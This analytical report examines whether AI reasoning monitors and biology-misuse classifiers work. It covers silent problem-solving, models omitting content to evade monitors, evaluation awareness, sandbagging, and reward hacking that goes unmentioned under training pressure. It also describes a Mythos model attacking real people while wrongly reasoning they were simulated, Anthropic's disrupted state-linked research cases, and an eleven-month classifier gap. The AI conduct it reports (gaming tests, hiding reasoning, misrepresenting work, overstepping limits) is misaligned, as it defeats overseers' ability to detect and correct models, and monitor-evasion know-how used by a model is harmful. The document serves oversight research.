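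OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* covers both situations with three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change something in the model's circumstances, much as Chen and colleagues did, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. In the second, the monitor must work out how the model reached its answer. In the third, the monitor must detect a property of the result, such as whether the model completed a forbidden side task. For the third kind, researchers need to know the right verdict, which is difficult when it is a matter of judgement.

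The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that monitors did better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model could be as capable and easier to monitor, but would need more computing power. Asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helped.

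The reply by Emmons and colleagues implies that written reasoning is likely to be most informative about the long, tailored help a novice would need to do dangerous biology, and least informative about the one missing fact an expert might ask for. A model that remembers a dangerous fact can state it without reasoning, so the written reasoning may add nothing to the answer. Planning months of laboratory work takes many steps that depend on one another, so more of the model's reasoning should appear in writing. This is an inference from experiments on other subjects.

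### Forty minutes of mathematics without any working

How much a model must write depends on how much it can do without writing. To measure this, AISI's researchers had models answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. They rated each problem by the estimated time a strong competition student would need, then looked for the hardest problems a model could solve.

GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6. The minutes measure how hard a problem is for a person, and the model itself may answer almost at once.

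The measure gives a rough estimate of how much reasoning someone who reads only the text can miss. A monitor could assume that an earlier model would have to write something down when a problem would take a good student ten minutes, but that assumption is no longer safe for Astra.

The exact figure is uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The estimate needs tasks the model often fails, but Astra did too well on many of the existing tasks for them to help locate the halfway point. Leaving out the tests it had mastered gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the model's best results. The post gives a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. AISI's figure is at the top of the likely range, but even the lower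 estimates exceed what AISI found for earlier models.

OpenAI studied where this ability comes from and found that it improves as a model gets better at predicting text during its initial training. Some changes to the network's architecture improve it too. One is recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* discusses OpenAI's use of recurrent depth and quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing."

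Better prediction also makes a model more useful, so developers are unlikely to give it up. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although it calls its measures imperfect.

AISI's result doesn't show that Astra hides anything, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when allowed to. Skill at competition mathematics also doesn't translate directly into skill at planning an experiment. In capability assessments, though, a short or empty chain of thought is now weak evidence that a model did little thinking. Testers can still use a probe to score the model's activations, but the probe can't give them the reasoning the model didn't write down.

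### Leaving things out when instructed

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning while they worked on a task. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty doing it consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. In a separate experiment, recent models were better than earlier ones at evading a monitor that had access only to their actions.

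AI models have quickly become better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September, according to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's measure of that control had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, for reasoning of the same length. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had even stronger control. Nobody noticed when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

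These experiments measure what models can do when told to. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. OpenAI similarly notes that Astra's worst results came mostly from tests in which researchers had told it to avoid detection. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than Sol did.

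Even so, this ability weakens one of the better arguments for reading a model's reasoning during a biology test, which is that a sandbagging model might reveal its plan there. A model with good control over its reasoning text could underperform without writing the plan down. Long tasks would offer some protection, because models still fail to control their reasoning on them. A tester would learn less from short virology questions.

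### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release alignment tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

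The 96% counts how often the thought of being tested occurred, but a model can have that thought without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure awareness that affects what a model does, using a method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

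The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show how often awareness was harmless. Mainly, cheema objects that Anthropic said little about which way the choices changed or by how much. A model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, in which case the audit would make it look safer than it is. Or it might have taken a forbidden step because it believed nobody could get hurt. Counting the affected transcripts doesn't show which of these happened.

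Mythos 5.2 faced questions about its conduct in both sets of tests. Recognising a biology test is less worrying in itself, because a multiple-choice paper on virology is obviously a test, and students usually try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. The danger is that a model might recognise that a high score in the subject has consequences, and hold back. Comparing its scores with and without a warning that high scores have consequences, as *Propensities Please* did, would detect this better than counting mentions of tests in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) sensibly covers test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

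### Predicting an unsafe answer before it is written

Misuse screening raises the narrower question of whether the reasoning shows in time that a dangerous answer is coming. Chan, Yong and Bach studied this in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025). They gave open reasoning models requests meant to draw out harmful answers, then had monitors predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. People, capable language models and specially trained classifiers used the text, and a simple probe used the activations the model computed while writing it.

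The probe did best, with an average F1 score 13 points higher (on a 100-point scale) than that of the best method that read the text. It also made useful predictions from only the first part of the reasoning. Much of its advantage came from cases in which the text increasingly suggested one kind of answer and the model gave the other, so a careful reader would have become more confident in the wrong prediction.

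Chan and colleagues' results are some of the most relevant evidence on written reasoning for a biology screen, because their monitors had to predict whether a model would give a user harmful help. A screen that made such predictions could block an answer before the model starts writing it. But the study covered harm in general, and the size of the probe's advantage depends on the task. For instance, Panfilov and colleagues' probes were hardly better at spotting deliberate errors in mathematics than GPT-5 was when it read the reasoning.

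Written reasoning can also contain a warning that the answer lacks. In a fraud case that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the model sometimes noted a harm in its reasoning but carried on with the task in its answer. Chen and colleagues had found a different mismatch, in which the reasoning omitted something that influenced the answer. A screen could use warnings in the reasoning when they appear, but their absence would not justify clearing a conversation.

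### How training can teach a model to keep quiet

Developers improve reasoning models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. If the reward also depends on what the reasoning says, a model can earn more reward by changing its wording but not its behaviour. For example, a model penalised for writing that it will cheat may learn to cheat without saying so in its reasoning.

Google measured this in an existing small training run that was not part of any product. In passages from Google's safety report that Cheng quotes, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. At the start, 11.2% of the hacks happened without any mention in the reasoning. By the end, 36.4% did. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common:

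1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that reward pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks, though it comes from a single small run.

Such pressure can arise by accident. Anthropic disclosed that written reasoning had leaked into the training rewards in an estimated 2.7% of episodes (attempts at a training task) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Google's results can't be scaled down to estimate the effect, because it depends on what the rewards favoured in those episodes. Rewards that favoured correct mathematics might do little, but rewards that penalised alarming remarks could remove the evidence safety testers look for.

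OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong direct pressure on written reasoning and will keep publishing monitorability results while it relies on monitoring that reasoning. Avoiding direct pressure may not be enough, because OpenAI's November study found that both reinforcement learning (reward-based training) and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

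There is also a reasonable case for training on the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) considers process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results. This might make models safer, and the Forum accepts that it could be the right choice even if it made reasoning less useful to monitors. In biology, a developer would have to weigh more responsible reasoning about dangerous requests against any loss in testers' ability to detect irresponsible reasoning.

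### Agents that misbehave and users who do

Much of AISI's work on written reasoning concerns agents that do something their users didn't ask for. AISI's primer says monitoring should reveal mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies nobody approved. Like OpenAI's misalignment monitor, such monitoring may not flag a model that helps with a weapon at a user's request.

Several other AISI findings also show limits to relying on written reasoning. Every model AISI examined for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in writing. AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview was much more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning, though the later Opus 4.7 did not appear to have this problem. Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation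 of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, which would have misled a monitor that took the reasoning at face value.

These results are weak evidence of whether a screen can recognise a dangerous virology request. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue. Reasoning is seldom the main clue in biological misuse, and biology screens like OpenAI's and Anthropic's rely mainly on the conversation and the model's activations, so they would lose little if written reasoning became useless.

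These findings matter more for capability assessment. A tester who wants to know why a model failed a biology task may have only its answer and its reasoning to examine. AISI's results on silent problem-solving, models' control over what they write and test awareness all make that reasoning harder to interpret, though none of them comes from a biology test. The findings on cheating suggest that a model could also appear more capable than it is. It could score well on an automated biology test by exploiting a flaw in the test, and its reasoning might not mention the flaw.

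AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### What outsiders are not allowed to read

Most people outside the leading companies never see raw reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that users would get a summary, for reasons that included competition, user experience, and monitoring. Rivals could train their own models on the raw text. For monitoring, OpenAI wanted the model to write its thoughts freely, so it did not want to train those thoughts to follow policy or please users. It also did not want to show people text that might break its rules.

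The last of these reasons is strong in biology, because a model might work through hazardous details in its reasoning and then leave them out of its answer. If users could read the reasoning, the company would have to screen it too, and would be tempted to train the model to write its reasoning more carefully. Google's experiment suggests what effects that training could have.

But when developers withhold the text, a summary may omit the one unguarded remark that mattered, and an outside biologist who sees a model fail a task can't check whether its reasoning contained the right answer. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's account of how monitorable its models are. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes a dispute among researchers over how much of Astra's reasoning still appears in text, which was partly about a process that most of them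 could not inspect.

Regulators and selected testers can get more access than other outsiders. According to The Next Web, developers file reports on monitorability with the EU's AI Office under the European Union's code of practice. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) argues that measurements of how well monitors perform could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs and what kind. OpenAI has released datasets and code so that others can repeat its tests, but outsiders can apply them fully only to models whose reasoning they are allowed to read.

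## Five biology research cases that Anthropic stopped in 2026

Outsiders see even less of users' conversations than of models' reasoning. One exception is Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it concerns hacking, surveillance and fraud, but it includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

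In all five cases, people had evaded restrictions on using Claude in certain countries, and Anthropic banned the accounts it found. The company does not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries. It says that they are working scientists and that naming them could put them at risk, and it does not claim they intended harm.

| Research | What the classifier did | Models | What Claude helped with |
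|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more harmful | Blocked the grant application | Not named | Later, editing of research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models, according to Anthropic | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Study planning, data analysis and writing |
| How orthopoxviruses escape the immune system | Allowed it | Opus 5 | A complete grant application |
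| Animal venoms as a source of medicines | Largely allowed it | Not named | Cataloguing toxins and designing new ones |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Largely allowed it | Not named | Design work and progress reports |

None of these cases involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

### A block that led to an investigation

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such work on chikungunya could lead to better vaccines, but it could also produce a more dangerous virus.

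The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic still investigated further, partly because of where the work would be done. The application appeared to describe a civilian project, but the researchers planned to do the work at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Klein still found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning.

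The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Many were virologists, with ties to both civilian and military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and then notified government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit documents about it.

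Anthropic therefore stopped some accounts but not the research. The platform also sent a competitor's model some requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. One company's block achieves little by itself if another company's model will help. In this case the block was probably more useful for detection, because it led Anthropic to a network that one grant application would not have revealed.

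### Bird flu research on weaker models

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks for a project on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs. About half of the people with confirmed infections have died, but the virus does not yet spread efficiently between people. Knowing which changes would let it spread this way could help scientists spot a dangerous natural strain early. The same knowledge could help someone create such a strain, and a laboratory accident could release it.

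The plan was at a very early stage, although the research group probably had samples of the virus. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on its stronger models reliably block this kind of work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical.

"Clerical" seems too modest a word for help with designing a study and prioritizing experiments. Anthropic's better argument is that neither model can do biology at an expert's level. The claim that the classifiers forced the researcher onto weaker models is also plausible but unproven. Anthropic mentions no blocked attempts on a stronger model, and the researcher could have chosen the older models for another reason, such as price.

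If the classifiers did have this effect, it had a drawback. Anthropic had given its older models less stringent safeguards because tests had shown that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Someone who moves to a weaker model gets worse answers but is blocked less often, and this researcher continued for weeks.

### A grant application in about an hour

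The chikungunya application can be compared with one about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicant was connected to a state-associated laboratory for infectious diseases and planned to work with live viruses. The applicant's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistical plan. The classifier did not block it because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus. But research into how a virus escapes the immune system is as useful for preserving or strengthening that ability as for removing it.

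Even careful readers can disagree about whether such work would make viruses more or less dangerous. Gounder, a physician, describes the application as a plan to make the viruses better at evading immune defences, whereas Anthropic says it focused on weakening the viruses. The discrepancy may be a simple misreading, but it shows how much a judgement can depend on a few words of description.

Anthropic does not say how good the application was, or how long the researcher would have needed to write it alone. Producing a complete draft in an hour is impressive, but experts found that even the later Mythos 5.1 tended to recombine published ideas and present optimistic plans. The draft is stronger evidence that Opus 5 saved the researcher a lot of work than that it supplied expertise the researcher lacked.

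### Toxin research that passed by design

The remaining two cases concerned toxins, which cannot spread from one person to another. In one, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals and then design improved versions. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Some of the compounds could also paralyse, and they derive from export-controlled toxins. A state-supported programme was behind the work.

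In the other, a researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins by computer as part of a national research programme, again mostly for medical purposes. The work also covered a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague.

Anthropic's classifier let most of this through, as intended. It is meant to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, while these users were professionals designing new compounds. Blocking such work would hold back medicine, since even botulinum toxin, which several countries once studied as a weapon, is now used to treat migraines.

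Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 because the users' locations broke its regional rules, so it never had to decide whether the research itself was acceptable. Its biology screen played little part in the bans. A scientist doing the same work from a permitted country would apparently have faced few obstacles.

### Whether a classifier can separate benefit from harm

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in these areas, because nobody can reliably tell a user's intent from highly technical text. It therefore sees restricting its most advanced biological capabilities to trusted users as the only safe way to offer them.

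Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 requests about a toxin read exactly alike, and two come from people who plan to hurt someone. A classifier has to apply the same rule to all of them. If it blocks every request, its recall and false-positive rate are both 100%. If it blocks half of them at random, both are 50% on average. Even with a better probe, no rule can make recall higher than the false-positive rate within such a group, except by luck.

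Real conversations are rarely identical, though, and in the five cases some of what worried Anthropic was in the text. The toxin researcher gave an instruction to be vague, and the venom researcher shared information that revealed the state's support. A monitor that read everything from one account could have detected these signs and passed the case to a person. The signs wouldn't have established the user's intent, but they would have been good reason for a closer look.

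A developer can also decide what to block without knowing anyone's intent, by considering how much harm the worst use of an answer could do. Anthropic's classifier applied this standard to the chikungunya application. It would have blocked the same request from an honest vaccine researcher, and Anthropic accepts that because a more transmissible virus could do enormous damage. A toxin that cannot spread would usually do less, so it makes sense to give medical research on toxins more freedom. This is compatible with the argument about intent, which is only that some honest researchers will be blocked wherever the limit is set.

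Checking users' identities doesn't reveal their intent either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could pass an identity check and sincerely describe a peaceful purpose. The check would work only if it also covered the institution and whoever was paying for the research.

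### Whether Claude's reasoning would have helped

Anthropic does not report examining Claude's written reasoning in any of the five biology cases, so we can only infer whether doing so would have helped. It probably would not have changed any of the final judgements.

With the chikungunya application, the classifier had already blocked the answer, and the remaining concern was about the institute. Anthropic's policy allowed the work on venoms and toxins, so the classifier would have been right to let the answer through even if Claude had written at length about possible misuse. The same was true of the orthopoxvirus application.

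Reading Claude's reasoning might have sped up some investigations. Over thousands of messages about bird flu, Claude may have noted in its reasoning that the planned experiments could produce a virus with pandemic potential. A monitor looking for such remarks could have alerted Anthropic sooner. But a monitor that read only the messages might have flagged the same risk, since the evidence was in the conversation.

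Claude's reasoning might also have included a guess about why the toxin researcher wanted vague descriptions. Claude could only have guessed, because scientists also withhold details to protect a patent or stay ahead of rivals. To learn the real reason, Anthropic would have needed information that Claude did not have.

Claude's reasoning could have been most useful for measuring how much Claude contributed. In the orthopoxvirus case, it might have shown whether the central hypothesis came from the user or from Opus 5. Activations seem less promising for this, since a probe's score cannot show whose idea something was. Knowing where the hypothesis came from would have improved Anthropic's estimate of uplift, which matters for assessing capabilities, but it would not have revealed what the applicant wanted the money for.

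### Reactions from outside experts

The main objection is that Anthropic did not show that the researchers intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens Anthropic discussed already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement does not prove harmful intent either, since the American armed forces, for example, study infectious diseases that could endanger their own troops.

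Koblentz accepts that people who get round Anthropic's access rules might want secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme. But scientists might also do it simply because they want the best tools for their work. An anonymous expert on AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help that their American and European colleagues get.

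Koblentz would judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientists' publications, their institution, their funding and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Most of this information doesn't appear in conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic's threat investigators may have looked at some of it, but outside experts can't repeat the check because the company withholds the names.

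Other experts were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official responsible for defence against biological weapons, reviewed the report before its release and told the *New York Times* that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw it in advance. Volz reports that she regarded the findings as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

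Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's evidence. The company says only that institutions linked to "state actors of concern" are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade Anthropic's controls. It says it is not claiming that Claude is making a biological attack imminent. Koblentz's objection applies more to Weber's reading than to Anthropic's conclusion, although Anthropic invites the stronger reading by presenting the cases under the heading of biological misuse.

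The cases also differ from the danger many experts fear most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw AI's chief threat as lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. The users in Anthropic's five cases were trained scientists backed by laboratories or institutions. Public evidence about novices still comes mostly from experiments.

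Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the attempts and publishing them, but objected that this was voluntary. No US policy requires companies to test their models for national security risks in biology. Inglesby wants the government to review the most powerful models. A government reviewer could also judge cases like these using intelligence that AI companies don't have.

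### Thirty-five research efforts

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not identify the projects or say how many it judged to have that potential.

The review suggests that an institution's name is a better reason to look closely at a project than to conclude that someone is doing harm. If, hypothetically, seven of the 35 projects had raised concern, flagging every project from these institutions would have been right one time in five. Even those seven would only have had the potential for misuse.

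It is still a much better starting point than a random sample of Claude's traffic, almost none of which would concern biology. But the figures come from one company's selection, and Anthropic gives no comparable count for universities in countries where it does business. Those universities might have a similar share of dual-use projects, which would make the institution's name less informative than it seems.

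### Stricter safeguards and trusted access

Anthropic says it could rule out that its 2025 models would give sophisticated users meaningful help, but can no longer rule this out for its current models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology.

As a deliberate safety margin, the Fable 5 classifier blocks some requests that are close to dual-use work but very probably harmless. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a quick backlash from AI researchers against Fable 5 passing blocked requests to an older model.

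That model is now Opus 5, which Anthropic says can't help a malicious user as much. But Opus 5 also drafted the orthopoxvirus application. Sending a dual-use request to it reduces the help a user gets, perhaps by a lot, but still leaves the user with a capable research assistant.

Anthropic's proposed solution is trusted access, which gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Approved scientists can use Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stay in place. When Anthropic announced the release of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had enrolled the program's first participants, but only US organisations could use the model. Life scientists can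 now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the *Life science research special access program*, for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls as well as what they want to do. It admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

Weber supports such limits and wants to keep researchers in Russia, China and North Korea from using these models. The limits will also hinder honest scientists, particularly those in excluded countries. Small laboratories and independent researchers may struggle to meet requirements that a pharmaceutical company can easily satisfy. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but a subscription does not lift Fable's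 restrictions on biology research.

Trusted access would have handled the five cases more simply than a classifier did. None of the users could have got approval without revealing who they were, and most would presumably have been rejected because of their location or institution. But trusted access protects only the models that a company puts behind it, and in the bird flu and orthopoxvirus cases, Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 were available without approval.

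### Keeping conversations for review

Anthropic also argues that it needs to keep conversations for a time so that it can investigate misuse. A month of questions about a virus can reveal the project behind them, even though each question may look routine on its own. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps nothing, and such an agreement hid part of the activity on the platform in the chikungunya case.

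According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default. This could be a serious drawback for biologists, whose prompts may contain unpublished results, trade secrets or patient information. Many research projects also last longer than 30 days, so an investigator might see only part of a plan developed over several months.

Anthropic's compromise is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. Conversations stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and automated checks run on them there. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, some cybersecurity customers can use Mythos 5.2 without data retention, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

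A drug company would probably prefer this arrangement to handing its research to Anthropic. It should also work well against a rogue employee, because the employer has strong reasons to investigate and knows what the person is supposed to be working on. It would offer much less protection if the institution itself were the concern, as in the chikungunya case, because its own staff would review the flagged conversations.

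## Eleven months in which Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run

Anthropic's classifiers read what the scientists asked in the five research cases, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not cover the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. On these platforms, paid workers talk to Claude and judge its answers, and Anthropic uses their judgements in training. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report for August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes the report, roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

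Outside vendors vetted these workers. Anthropic now says many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", who are people with only basic technical training seeking a known type of weapon. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with Claude. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

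### One setting with two effects

The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking answers, which can be reasonable when staff are testing a model. It also stopped the system from recording flagged traffic, so nothing from the platforms reached the people who review flags.

The setting turned off the record as well as the blocking, so the platforms produced no flags, just as if nobody had asked anything dangerous. If it had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would have kept receiving flagged conversations from the platforms, and somebody would probably have asked why Claude's answers had gone through. There was also no sudden drop in flags to notice, because the classifiers had never covered this traffic, even when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. Red-teamers on the platforms were sending requests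 that should have set off a classifier, but testers often work on models without safeguards, so getting an answer may not have surprised them.

Anthropic had assumed in its plans that exemptions would be deliberate. In October 2024, the company wrote on its Responsible Scaling Policy page that it would vet partners who needed weaker safeguards, as a "compensating control". In its February 2026 risk report, it listed manual vetting of exempt users among its protections. The gap was still open then, and thousands of people had exemptions without being vetted, because staff could vet only the exempt users they knew about.

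### Reading the transcripts afterwards

Anthropic had no record of flags, so it had to go back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent and flag harmful biological content. Unlike the classifiers that should have been running, which had learned from labelled examples, Sonnet 5 worked from written instructions. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
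|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual use. Anthropic concluded the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk of a real attack, partly because most of the conversations were short.

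Screening after the fact cannot stop an answer, but it has some advantages over live screening. No user is waiting, so a developer can use a large model and take as long as it needs. The number of transcripts is no longer much of an obstacle. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a larger search, in which Anthropic found four cybersecurity tests where its models had reached the open internet.

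*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the biology review as covering retained transcripts. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' conversations for 30 days by default. If an eleven-month gap affected those customers, a review at the end could cover only about the last 9% of it.

### What the review may have missed

The biggest unknown is Sonnet 5's recall. The 378 red-teaming transcripts show that it could recognise deliberately dangerous requests, but not how many others it missed.

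The review raised only about one flag for every 111,000 exchanges. Anthropic's live system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic in its trial run, and at that rate it would have stopped about 66,500 of the 133 million exchanges. The comparison is rough, because workers' conversations differ from ordinary traffic and one transcript can contain many exchanges. Sonnet 5 may also have given other transcripts a lower risk rating. Still, the review flagged so little that it could have missed quite a lot.

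Anthropic uses language models to review much of its staff's Claude use afterwards, looking for misbehaviour by the model. A second stage filters out false alarms before researchers see the results. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the correct flags. The figures don't carry over to finding dangerous biology, which is a different task, but a biology review that keeps its list of flags short faces the same trade-off.

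If Sonnet 5 was given only the human turns, it could also have missed exchanges where an innocent-looking question got a dangerous answer. Anthropic had already addressed this weakness in its live classifiers.

Nothing suggests that any of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from a real attacker, but the random sample of 30 is weak evidence that none did. Anthropic says that an attacker could have got in by taking a red-teaming job, and such a person's requests would have looked like part of the work. If one transcript had come from an attacker, the sample would have had only an 8% chance of including it. If ten had, it would have had about a 43% chance of missing them all.

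Anthropic's point about short conversations rests on its view that serious help with a weapon takes sustained use over weeks. That is plausible for novices. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, or about eight a day for eleven months. Although most of this was presumably assigned work, a worker had plenty of opportunity to spread one project over many short conversations, each of which might have looked harmless. A review that judged each transcript separately would have had trouble finding it.

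Mowshowitz doubts that an attacker would need sustained use, because someone stuck on only one or two problems might get substantial help from a single conversation. The length of the conversations does not rule that out.

The evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion that widespread misuse is unlikely, since even a mediocre review should have found some of it. It is much weaker evidence that no single careful person misused the models.

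### Recall applies only to what a screen reads

Anthropic ran the trial of its newest classifiers, and published the results, while the gap was open. Those results may be entirely accurate, but they describe traffic that the classifiers read. To know what share of all dangerous exchanges a developer catches, one also needs the coverage, meaning the share of dangerous exchanges that occur where the screen is running:

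overall recall = measured recall × coverage

In the earlier example, 100 of a million exchanges are dangerous, and the screen has a recall of 95%. If the screen mistakenly doesn't run on 1% of the traffic and the dangerous exchanges are spread evenly, one of them goes unscreened. The screen then catches about 94 of the 100 instead of 95, so the mistake makes little difference.

Now suppose that people with dangerous requests have discovered that one route is never blocked, and 30 of the 100 dangerous exchanges go that way. Coverage falls to 70%, and the screen catches

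0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%

of them. The unscreened traffic is still only 1% of the total, and a test on the screened traffic would still give a recall of 95%. Even a perfect classifier would catch only 70 of the 100, while running the existing one everywhere would catch 95. A better probe or a more thoughtful reasoning monitor cannot make up for traffic that it never receives.

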